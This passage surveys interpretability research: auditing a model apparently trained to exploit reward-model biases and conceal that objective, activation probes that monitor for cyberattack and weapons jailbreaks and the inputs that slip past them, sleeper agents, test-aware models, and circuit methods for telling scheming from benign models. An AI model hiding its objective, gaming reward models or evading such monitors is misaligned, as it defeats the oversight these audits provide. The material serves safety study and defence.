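The objective concerned reward models, which score a language model's answers during training in place of human raters. A language model can get higher scores by exploiting biases in the reward model. Marks and colleagues trained their model to do this and to conceal it. They began with invented documents describing 52 biases, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate in them or for answers that end by recommending a film. One of the biases was that reward models give extremely low scores to answers admitting that such flaws affect a model's behaviour, so a model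 can avoid those scores by concealing that it exploits the biases.

*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) repeated the procedure on Llama 3.3, an open model with 70 billion weights.

1. They trained the model on the same invented documents, so that it learned about the biases.
2. They had it write several answers to each prompt, counted how many biases each answer exploited, and trained the model to prefer the two highest-scoring answers to the two lowest-scoring. They left five of the biases out of this stage.
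3. They used Claude to interrogate the model, and trained the model to prefer answers that hid its objective to answers that revealed it.

After the second stage, the model also exploited the five biases it had only read about, which suggests that it had learned a general aim rather than a list of habits. After the third stage, it almost never confessed, even when the interrogator already knew the secret. Sheshadri and colleagues also tried two indirect approaches, asking the model to write the user's side of the conversation or to complete a text about "the assistant" in the third person. These had revealed something about the biases in 1.2% and 11.4% of samples, respectively, from Marks and colleagues' model, but both almost always failed in the replication.

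Sheshadri and colleagues did find a trace of the objective using an SAE that another group had trained on the ordinary Llama model. They looked at the 20 features most active at the token that opens the assistant's turn. One of these was also active wherever the model exploited a bias, whether by adding needless decimal places, recommending films or urging people to vote. It was active on the invented documents as well, so the model seems to have connected these different habits with what it had read about reward models.

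It is unclear how much this would have helped an auditor. In the original Llama model, the same feature responds mostly to chemistry and other technical text, and also to text about machine learning. An auditor who saw only those examples might have labelled it "technical content" and looked no further. Sheshadri and colleagues knew what they were looking for, and say they don't know whether the feature would have led a blinded team to the objective. Google DeepMind counts extracting a hidden goal among the successes of SAEs. However, the training data for the SAE in Marks and colleagues' interpretability audit included the invented documents, an advantage an auditor of someone else's model might not have.

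AI systems can now do some of this work. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an AI investigator that talks to a model, analyses data and uses interpretability tools, and that succeeded at the challenge the human teams had faced. In a simpler example from the same paper, the investigator used interpretability to form the hypothesis that a model recommended bottled water too often, then tested and confirmed it.

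Anthropic has since released AuditBench, a set of 56 models with planted behaviours, to compare the tools such investigators use. Tools that use the model's internals sometimes helped, but the investigator did best with tools that use only the model's outputs. Models taught their behaviour through invented documents were also easier to audit than those taught through demonstrations. The hidden objective was taught partly through documents, so success in finding it may make auditing look easier than it usually is.

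### Probes that watch for misuse

Of these uses, companies have taken monitoring furthest. To catch dangerous requests, a company can have a second language model read every conversation, but this may double the cost if the second model is as capable as the first. A probe instead reads activations that the first model has already computed. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that a probe reading every layer of an open model with 27 billion weights needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with four billion weights needs about eight billion, more than 20,000 times as many.

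Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes to detect prompts that ask Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks. The task is hard because people who defend computer systems ask very similar questions. The researchers compared the probes with Gemini itself, prompted to classify the same requests, and tested all the classifiers on kinds of input that differed from the probes' training examples.

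| | Simple linear probe | Improved probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| **False alarms** | | | |
| Ordinary coding requests | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless security questions | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Very long harmless prompts | 0.5% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| **Missed attacks** | | | |
| Short prompts | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Very long prompts | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Conversations that gradually turn harmful | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
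| Known jailbreaks | 70.5% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Attacks that another model disguised | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The simple probe missed nearly every attack in a very long prompt because it averages its readings over all the tokens. Suppose it gives each attack token a reading of 5 and every other token a reading of −1, and flags a prompt if the average is above zero. If the attack takes up 100 tokens of a 200-token prompt, the average is 2, and the probe flags it. If the same 100 tokens are in a 900,000-token prompt, the average is −0.999, and the probe misses the attack.

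One remedy is to use the highest reading instead of the average, but this can cause false alarms because a long prompt contains more harmless tokens that might get a high reading by accident. One probe of this kind raised false alarms on 44% of the long harmless prompts. The improved probe in the table takes a weighted average over each stretch of ten tokens and then uses the highest of these averages, so an isolated high reading counts for less but a short attack still stands out. Kramár and colleagues also trained a simpler kind of probe directly on long prompts. Its overall error was slightly lower, but training it took 22 times the resources needed to train on short prompts.

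The paper's weighted measure of error penalises false alarms on ordinary requests most heavily. On this measure, the best probe, which was trained on long prompts, scored 2.38%, compared with 2.04% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.21% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These results contradict a statement in the paper that one of its new probes outperforms every language model it was compared with. The better-supported claim is that probes come close to the language models' performance at less than one ten-thousandth of the cost.

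A small rate of false alarms still matters when attacks are rare. Suppose 100 out of every million requests are attacks. At the error rates for short prompts, the improved probe would catch 91 of them and raise about 7,000 false alarms, so only one alarm in 78 would be real. Refusing every flagged request would annoy many innocent users. Kramár and colleagues therefore use the probe alone for clear cases and send uncertain ones to a language model. When they sent 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the combination made fewer errors than either classifier alone, although the margins of error were wide. Their findings informed the probes that Google has deployed in Gemini, but the researchers say their methods do little against attackers who adapt to the monitor.

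Cunningham and colleagues built a similar system at Anthropic to protect Claude Sonnet 4.5 against jailbreaks that seek information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Their probe scores the conversation while Claude is writing, so it has to score each part of an answer before the rest exists. This makes training harder, because the labels apply only to whole conversations. If two conversations open with the same harmless chemistry question and only one becomes dangerous, ordinary training would push the probe towards rating the shared opening as 50% likely to be harmful.

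The researchers addressed this by giving tokens more weight in training when the probe is more confident of harm. The weight grows exponentially with the probe's reading, so a token with a reading of 3 counts about 400 times as much as one with a reading of −3. The probe can then treat the opening as harmless with almost no training penalty. They also averaged the readings over 16 tokens at a time during training. On about 7,000 conversations from people paid to attack the system, a probe with both changes let about 1.4% of attacks succeed. It did better than a small separate classifier and nearly as well as one three times larger, built from Claude Haiku 4.5. The probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often, so it may respond partly to the topic.

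The probe and the separate classifiers also tended to make different mistakes, so combining them worked better than combining two classifiers. In the final system, the probe checks every conversation and passes suspicious ones to the Haiku classifier, and the system decides whether to refuse using a weighted average of their scores. Anthropic tried it on real traffic for a month from December 2025, measuring what it would have done. The probe passed on about 5.5% of traffic, and the whole system would have refused 0.05%, or about one in 110 of the conversations the probe passed on. Cunningham and colleagues don't say how much of that 0.05% was real attacks, so the false-alarm rate could be anywhere up to 0.05%.

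The system clearly saves computation. It adds 3.5% as much as Anthropic's previous generation of classifiers did, and about an eighth as much as a two-stage system without probes. The evidence that it is also harder to break is weaker. Attackers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts, compared with five in 569,000 attempts on the two-stage system without probes. At that rate, they would be expected to find between one and two in 198,000 attempts, so finding only one could easily be luck. The new system also refused slightly more traffic than the one without probes, at 0.050% compared with 0.036%.

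### Where sparse autoencoders fell short

These monitors use ordinary probes trained on labelled examples. Google DeepMind had expected SAEs to do better, because a probe that relies on a few interpretable features should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns in its training data and so should cope better with unfamiliar inputs. The team says this prediction was mostly false. SAEs did similarly badly at unlearning, the removal of particular knowledge from a model.

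Steering has been another disappointment. Researchers often measure it with AxBench, a benchmark in which a language model reads the steered model's answers and gives three marks from 0 to 2. The marks are for bringing in the intended concept, following the user's instruction and writing fluently. The overall score is their harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

Marks of 1, 2 and 2 give a score of 1.5. If any mark is 0, the score is 0, so a feature that makes a model write fluently about cake scores 0 if the answer ignores the question. Many SAE features with clear meanings steer poorly. According to Wang and colleagues' 2025 preprint, Arad and colleagues replied in 2025 that SAE steering works well if researchers choose features by their effect on the model's output.

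*Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether more interpretable SAEs are better for steering. The researchers trained 90 SAEs on three open models with two to nine billion weights, using five SAE designs and six levels of sparsity. To measure interpretability, they had a language model describe a feature from examples and then predict which new texts would activate it. They measured steering with AxBench.

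The two rankings agreed only weakly, with a Kendall correlation of 0.298 on a scale from −1 to 1. Ignoring ties, this means that the more interpretable SAE steered better in about 65% of pairs, where chance would give 50%. The correlation was strongest for the sparsest SAEs, at 0.54, and close to zero or negative for the least sparse.

To find the features that steer best, Wang and colleagues then amplified one feature at a time and measured how much this changed the model's confidence in its most likely next tokens. Choosing features with a large effect raised steering scores by 52.5% on average compared with Arad and colleagues' method. When SAEs were scored on these features alone, the correlation between interpretability and steering scores fell to about zero.

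The study compares whole SAEs by their average scores, so it doesn't show that a particular feature with a clear meaning will steer badly. Picking only strong features also narrows the range of steering scores, which alone can weaken a correlation. Still, a good description of when a feature is active is little help in predicting what will happen when researchers amplify it, and they can easily test that directly.

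### Discovering a concept and acting on it

SAEs seem more useful when researchers don't yet know what to look for, because they have to name a concept before they can train a probe or write contrasting prompts for it. A Google DeepMind team considers SAEs powerful for discovery, but thinks researchers who already have a clear concept to study do better to build a set of examples of it. The team has therefore made SAEs a lower priority, though it doesn't call them useless.

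The Sonnet 4.5 audit involved both kinds of work. Researchers used an SAE to find features for fake and fictional content that had strengthened during training, which gave them evidence about what had changed. According to Google DeepMind, once the researchers had the idea, a pair of one-sentence prompts gave them the most effective direction. The SAE features were nearly as effective, though. When Anthropic had another model hold longer conversations with Sonnet 4.5 to look for bad behaviour, the directions that increased several kinds of it included the SAE feature for fake or suspicious content and the prompt pair for fictional and real scenarios. Sonnet 4.5 had also been writing that it was in a test, so the SAE wasn't the only clue.

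Discovery also needs a different kind of evidence. A company can judge a probe by its error rates on labelled examples, but when an SAE suggests that a model has an unexpected concept, there are no labelled examples yet. The feature's label is also a guess, and Anthropic had a language model write most of its labels. Researchers have to test such a label, as the auditing agent did with bottled water.

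Anthropic has continued to use features in its audits. Another of its system cards has sections on steering against evaluation awareness and on monitoring features when a model deceives by leaving information out. *White-Box Interpretability*, an independent summary of Anthropic's work on its 2026 model Claude Mythos Preview, lists SAE features for strategic manipulation, avoiding suspicion and guilt over wrongdoing. It reports that the researchers also estimated which features causally affected the model's behaviour, rather than relying on the features' labels.

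The problem that prompted the Sonnet 4.5 experiment, that models can recognise when they are being tested, has grown. In its 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that the model mentions being tested much more often than earlier models did, and that its internal representations largely distinguish evaluations from real use. So far the effects on its behaviour have been modest.

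## When is knowing the feature not enough?

A probe or steering vector that passes its tests can still fail in use. Some of these failures require better tests, and others require knowledge of the circuit.

### Probes that follow the wrong property

Suppose researchers train a probe to tell professors' biographies from nurses', using examples in which all the professors are men and all the nurses are women. A direction for profession and a direction for gender then separate the examples equally well, so the researchers can't tell from the data which one the probe has found. On a test set with equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses, a probe for profession will still be right, but a probe for gender will be right only half the time. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, deliberately built a classifier with this flaw so they could try to repair it.

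The obvious remedy is to collect examples that separate the two properties, here female professors and male nurses. This requires no knowledge of circuits. Google used harmless security questions in the same way for its misuse probes, since these questions share a topic with cyberattacks but have a different purpose.

However, someone has to suspect the confusion first, and suitable examples have to exist. Such examples are hard to find for deception, because researchers can rarely be sure that a model is deceiving them. Barez and colleagues point out that when a probe for deceptive reasoning raises an alarm, researchers still need to intervene on the model to check whether the alarm is real. If it is, they need to analyze the mechanism in more detail to find out why the model deceives.

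### Links that break on new inputs

Steering vectors and monitors can work well on inputs like those used to develop them and much worse on others. For example, Google's simple probe failed on very long prompts. The researchers found this by testing such prompts, and they largely fixed it without needing to know how Gemini represents cyberattacks.

Tests like this cover only the changes that researchers think to try. The Clock and the Pizza are a clear example of what a test can miss, since two networks with the same circles can respond very differently when a researcher removes one frequency. Training a model against a detector may also teach the model to evade it, so a link that held before training may not hold afterwards.

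### Features that nobody has found

If researchers find a feature for deception, they know that the model represents deception in some form. If they search an SAE's dictionary and find no deception mechanism, they can conclude only that the SAE didn't reveal one, because its features may not match the model's own. Barez and colleagues note a similar limit in behavioural tests, which can confirm that a model has an ability but not that it lacks one.

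Many uses don't require a complete list of features. A monitor that catches most attacks, for example, is still worth having. Features can also reveal behaviour that ordinary tests miss. Barez and colleagues cite work from 2024 on "sleeper agents", models that researchers had trained to hide bad behaviour during evaluations. Another team detected the hidden behaviour from the models' activations, but it had the advantage of knowing the behaviour was there. Barez and colleagues add that better training may eventually prevent some of the failures that researchers now have to look for inside the model, but AI safety researchers disagree about whether it will.

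### Features may not be the units of computation

Even a list of features that accounts for every activation may divide the computation in the wrong places. For example, the French word for "small" has four forms, depending on whether the noun is masculine or feminine and singular or plural. A model might store gender in one variable and singular or plural in another.

| Form | Gender and number | Activation |
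|---|---|---|
| petit | Masculine singular | (1, 1) |
| petite | Feminine singular | (−1, 1) |
| petits | Masculine plural | (1, −1) |
| petites | Feminine plural | (−1, −1) |

Two variables, gender and number, are enough to reproduce every one of these activations exactly, and so are four features, one for each form. An SAE would tend to learn the four features, because only one of them is active at a time. But a researcher who had only the four features would not know that the same change, adding (2, 0), turns *petite* into *petit* and *petites* into *petits*.

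It is also unclear which units to start from. Researchers turned to SAEs because single neurons seemed hard to interpret, but *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues) reports that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of units as SAE features. So sparsity alone can't show which units the model uses.

The four features are still useful because, if the model treats all feminine plurals alike, researchers can test four cases instead of every sentence. The mismatch matters when they want to predict the effect of an untested change, or how the model will handle a case outside the four.

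### Gao's argument for full understanding

In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Gao argues that one reason to try to understand models fully is that different hypotheses about a model often predict the same behaviour. A well-intentioned model and a scheming one, which behaves well only until it can safely pursue some other goal, might give the same answers in every test. Gao compares such tests to debugging a program by printing out a few values. Each test yields little information, and the results together can mislead. Understanding the mechanism is more like using a debugger, which quickly shows programmers which of their assumptions were wrong.

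His second reason is that future systems will probably look very different from current ones. Researchers who know why a safety method works, rather than only that it works, have a better idea of which changes might break it. The method is then more likely to keep working, or at least to show signs of trouble before it fails.

The critic who replied to Gao's essay argues that full understanding is impossible even if a person only has to answer one question at a time. To be certain of any answer, the person would have to show that no hidden structure anywhere in the model invalidates it, which requires knowing everything about the model. Gao could settle for answers that are more reliable than those from simpler methods, but the critic says it's then unclear why his programme should be called ambitious rather than pragmatic. The critic still supports most of the research and thinks many of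 its directions are more likely to apply to very different future systems.

The critic is right about guarantees, but Gao's first argument doesn't depend on them. Finding a bug with a debugger is useful even though it doesn't show that the program has no others. To distinguish scheming from good intentions, researchers need to understand the parts of the mechanism where the two hypotheses differ, which is more than a feature but less than the whole model.

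Gao admits that every existing technique scores zero on the strongest tests available. One demanding test is causal scrubbing, in which researchers replace activations throughout a model with activations from other inputs that their explanation treats as equivalent. If the explanation is right, the model's performance should barely change. Gao sees the low scores as room for measurable progress. Another reader agrees, and thinks "promising" should mean the work could produce useful results after ten years, perhaps with a lot of help from AI.

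### Removing an unwanted cue from a classifier

*Sparse Feature Circuits* uses a circuit to try to stop a classifier from relying on gender to recognise professions when no examples of female professors or male nurses are available. The method is called SHIFT (Sparse Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming).

1. They use SAEs to find features in the language model's activations, and keep whatever the SAEs fail to reconstruct as an error term.
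2. They estimate how much each feature affects the classifier's output and keep those with large effects.
3. A person examines each of these features and judges whether it is relevant to the task.
4. They ablate the features that the person considers irrelevant.

Ablating thousands of features one at a time would take too long, so the researchers use an approximation in step 2. They calculate how steeply the output changes as a feature gets stronger, then multiply this slope by the change in the feature's strength. If the output rises by 0.5 for each unit of a feature whose current strength is 4, removing that feature should lower the output by about 2. A single backward pass through the network, the procedure normally used in training, gives the slopes for all the features at once. Marks and colleagues found the estimates accurate except in the earliest layers, where they were too low, so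 they used a slower version that averages the slope over ten points between the feature's old and new strengths.

"Sparse Feature Circuits" reports that using SHIFT to ablate the irrelevant features made the classifier generalise better. The person doing this needed to know which features influenced the output and what they represented, but not how one feature gives rise to another. SHIFT therefore belongs on the second rung of the ladder of knowledge, intervention, though it takes its list of important features from a circuit.

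The circuits were harder to understand in full. Marks and colleagues tested their method on grammatical agreement, where "The athlete that the managers like" should be followed by "does" rather than "do". They replaced everything outside the circuit with its average and measured how much of the model's performance remained. In Pythia-70M, a circuit with 100 parts preserved most of the performance, while a circuit made of neurons needed about 1,500 parts to preserve half. In Gemma-2-2B, the figures were 500 and about 50,000. The researchers acknowledge that this comparison is unfair to neurons, because some of the 100 or 500 parts are error terms, each of which can carry far more information than a neuron. They also evaluated only the later two thirds of each circuit.

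The circuits interpreted by hand were smaller, to keep the work manageable. They had 86 parts in Pythia-70M and 223 in Gemma-2-2B. Some features detected whether the main subject was singular or plural and favoured matching verbs. Others carried this information to the end of the clause about the managers. These circuits are understandable, but each preserved only 21% of the performance.

### Models with few connections

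Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) instead trained models that should be easier to interpret from the start. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they trained small transformers on Python code and, after each update, set all but the largest entries in every weight matrix to zero. They gradually reduced the number of nonzero weights during training, leaving only about one in 1,000 in the sparsest models. A neuron with few connections can't spread a concept over hundreds of other neurons, so these models should rely less on superposition.

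The researchers then tested the models on 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string of text with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could reach a loss of 0.15 with everything outside it fixed at its average value. This loss corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right answer. The circuits they found were therefore sufficient for the tasks. They were also necessary, because ablating only the circuit severely damaged performance. On average, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary, "dense" model that predicted code equally well.

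The circuit for closing strings has just 12 parts and 9 connections. One neuron is active at any opening quotation mark. Another neuron's activation is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string, where that signal determines whether the closing mark is double or single. The circuit's four main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, but this task uses only 9. The researchers took roughly a day to interpret each of the three circuits they studied by hand.

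A second circuit determines whether a list should end with one closing bracket or two. It detects opening brackets and averages the result over all the tokens so far. If the average is high enough, the model treats the list as nested and writes two brackets.

| Text | Opening brackets | Tokens | Average | Closing brackets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple list | 1 | 10 | 0.10 | One |
| Nested list | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | Two |
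| Long nested list | 2 | 20 | 0.10 | One (wrong) |
| Simple list after a comment with two stray brackets | 3 | 15 | 0.20 | Two (wrong) |

Gao and colleagues predicted both mistakes from the circuit and then got the model to make them. Long lists also misled dense models of similar ability. Someone who knew only that one direction tracks how deeply a list is nested would have had no particular reason to try longer lists or stray brackets. Here the third rung of the ladder provided, as it should, a prediction about inputs the researchers had not tried.

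Sparse models are clearer, but they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of the same ability, and the researchers have had trouble scaling them beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping them interpretable. They have also tried to use a sparse model to explain an existing dense one, training the two to work in parallel with "bridges" that translate activations between them. When they changed the sparse model's representation of the quotation mark type and translated the change, the dense model became much more likely to write a single mark instead of a double one. A second experiment, on ending a line of code with a colon, had a weaker effect.

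Gao and colleagues suggest training a bridged model only on a narrow but important set of inputs, such as those involving deception or refusal. They also acknowledge that more capable models may perform complex tasks in ways that have no simple description, which would limit what any method of full reverse-engineering can achieve.

### When a small circuit misdescribes the model

A small circuit that performs a task isn't necessarily the one that the model uses. Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, reproduced the main results with models trained on simple stories, then tried the same kind of search on a nonsense task. The correct next word was "is" after a phrase about a man and "when" after a phrase about a woman. The search found a circuit of about 30 parts that was right more than 95% of the time. The sensible version of the task, choosing between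 "he" and "she", needed about 10 parts. It is somewhat reassuring that the nonsense task needed more parts, but the search should not have found such a good circuit for an ability the model had no reason to learn.

Drori also compared how the same parts behaved in the circuit and in the complete model. In the complete model, an attention head found the name in the sentence by attending strongly to it. In the circuit, the same head attended equally to every word but still worked, because the search had kept only signals that were strong on names and weak elsewhere. Another part detected questions in the circuit but not in the complete model.

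The most worrying result concerned sentences like "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged him". Drori searched for circuits using only sentences with one male and one female name. A circuit could therefore choose the pronoun by matching the first name's gender or by taking the opposite of the second name's gender. Both methods give the same answer on every sentence used in the search, but different answers when the two names have the same gender. The complete model gave the right pronoun in 81% of same-gender sentences. Of 100 searches with different random starting points, 77 found a circuit that met the target loss, but many of these circuits were almost always wrong on same-gender sentences.

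Drori blames the search rather than the sparse training, and notes that replacing ablated parts with zeros instead of averages may have made the circuits less faithful. A reader of the post suggests that a search that can ablate many parts at once can select parts whose effects cancel in a way that produces the right answer. The reader recommends ablating random or deliberately unfavourable selections instead.

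These findings show that circuit size is a poor measure of understanding, but they undermine the bracket circuit less because it correctly predicted mistakes in the complete model. Many of Drori's circuits failed that kind of test.

### Explaining one weight at a time

A circuit describes what some weights do for one task, but the same weights may do something else for another. One reader of Gao's essay asks whether researchers could explain a model correctly on every small region of its inputs and still have no explanation that holds for all of them. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026) examines when each weight matters across the model's ordinary range of text, rather than on a chosen task.

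They set one weight to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed most. A language model then wrote up to 100 candidate descriptions of those places as short computer programs, such as "the current word is *import* or *from*". To score a description, the researchers restored the weight only where the description was true, then only where it was false. Suppose that the model's normal loss is 2.000 and that it rises to 2.010 without the weight. If restoring the weight where the description is true brings the loss down to 2.001, the description recovers 90% of the effect:

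1 − (2.001 − 2.000) / (2.010 − 2.000) = 0.9

If restoring the feature everywhere outside the description gives a loss of 2.009, only 10% of the effect lies outside the description. A description passed if restoring the feature where it applied recovered at least 75% of the effect and restoring it everywhere else recovered no more than 25%. The description also had to apply to no more than half of the text, because a description such as "everywhere" would recover the whole effect without explaining anything.

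| Model | Passed on one new sample of text | Passed reliably on ten new samples |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M (dense) | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The percentages refer to nonzero weights. A conference abstract of this work, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, gives the more favourable range of 17% to 35% for sparse models, which matches the single-sample test. The stricter test shows a larger relative gap between sparse and dense models, but a smaller share of weights passes it. Even in the best model, 85% of the nonzero weights have no reliable description of this kind.

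The descriptions also cover only when a weight matters, not what it computes. Most refer to a single word or its immediate neighbours, and the format can't express ideas such as "this phrase refers to a person", so Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim regard their figures as a lower bound. The method did show that one neuron that seemed simply to detect numbers had nine incoming weights with separate roles, some for one-digit numbers and others for two or three digits. The label "detects numbers" was correct but left out how the neuron detects them.

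A small network doesn't guarantee an explanation either. *AlgZoo*, a post from January 2026, presents models with fewer than 1,500 weights, described in its title as "uninterpreted". Nobody has shown that these models can't be explained, but researchers have largely explained the modular-addition network, which has well over 100 times as many weights.

### Self-repair and other obstacles in large models

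Another reason circuits are hard to establish in large models is that backups take over from ablated parts. Researchers call this self-repair or the hydra effect.

Suppose two attention heads add 3 and 2 points to the score of the right answer. A third, a "negative head", lowers the score of whichever answer the other heads boost, here by 40%, so the final score is 5 − 2 = 3. When researchers ablate the head that adds 3 points, the other still adds 2 and the negative head removes only 0.8. The score falls by 1.8 to 1.2, although the ablated head had contributed 3. If a backup head also becomes active and adds 1.5 points, the negative head removes 1.4 of the resulting 3.5, so the final score is 2.1 and the drop is only 0.9. A researcher who measured importance by this drop would put the head's contribution at less than a third of its real value.

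To find backup mechanisms, researchers have to ablate parts of the model in combination. GPT-J's 448 attention heads form about 100,000 pairs and nearly 15 million groups of three, and larger models have many more. This makes it hard in practice to show that no hidden mechanism will take over. Barez and colleagues mention the hydra effect as one reason researchers may correctly identify a mechanism and confirm it by experiment, yet still be unable to control the behaviour reliably.

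SAE reconstruction error is another obstacle. Marks and colleagues kept the error terms in their circuits to measure how much the errors mattered. When they removed the errors in the main activations passed between layers, performance fell severely, and adding more features could not fully restore it. Removing the errors inside attention layers and MLPs did less harm. The errors therefore contain information that the models need and that nobody has described. An auditor who examined every labelled feature would still miss this part of the computation.

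Most methods for finding circuits explain the choice of a single token, whereas behaviours that matter for safety, such as deception, may unfold over a long answer. In mixture-of-experts models, a patch can also change which experts later layers use, so researchers can't easily tell whether the output changed because of the information they inserted or because of the change in experts. Barez and colleagues mention models with 8 to 256 experts per layer, and some models have more.

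### How much knowledge each use requires

Knowing the features is enough when researchers can observe the result they care about and test it on realistic examples. Researchers need the circuit when they have to predict results they can't observe in advance. The table applies this distinction to the main uses, with rung numbers from the ladder of knowledge. Nobody has reached the highest rung for a production model.

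| Use | Rung needed | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Flagging a known kind of misuse | 1. Detection | Labelled examples show how often the probe is wrong, if they resemble real use |
| Checking whether a model behaves worse when it doesn't recognise a test | 2. Intervention | Researchers can compare its behaviour with and without steering, and use random directions as a control |
| Removing an unwanted cue from a classifier | 2. Intervention | A person needs to know which features affect the output and what they stand for, but not how they arise |
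| Predicting which untried inputs will cause mistakes | 3. Circuit | The mistakes follow from how the model computes the feature, as with the averaged brackets |
| Editing one fact without harming others | 3. Circuit | The editor needs to know what else uses the same parts |
| Distinguishing a scheming model from a well-intentioned one that behaves identically | 3. Circuit, at least | The two differ only in what produces the behaviour |
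| Proving that a model lacks an ability or will never misbehave | 4. Full reverse-engineering of the whole model | Any unexplained part could contain an exception |
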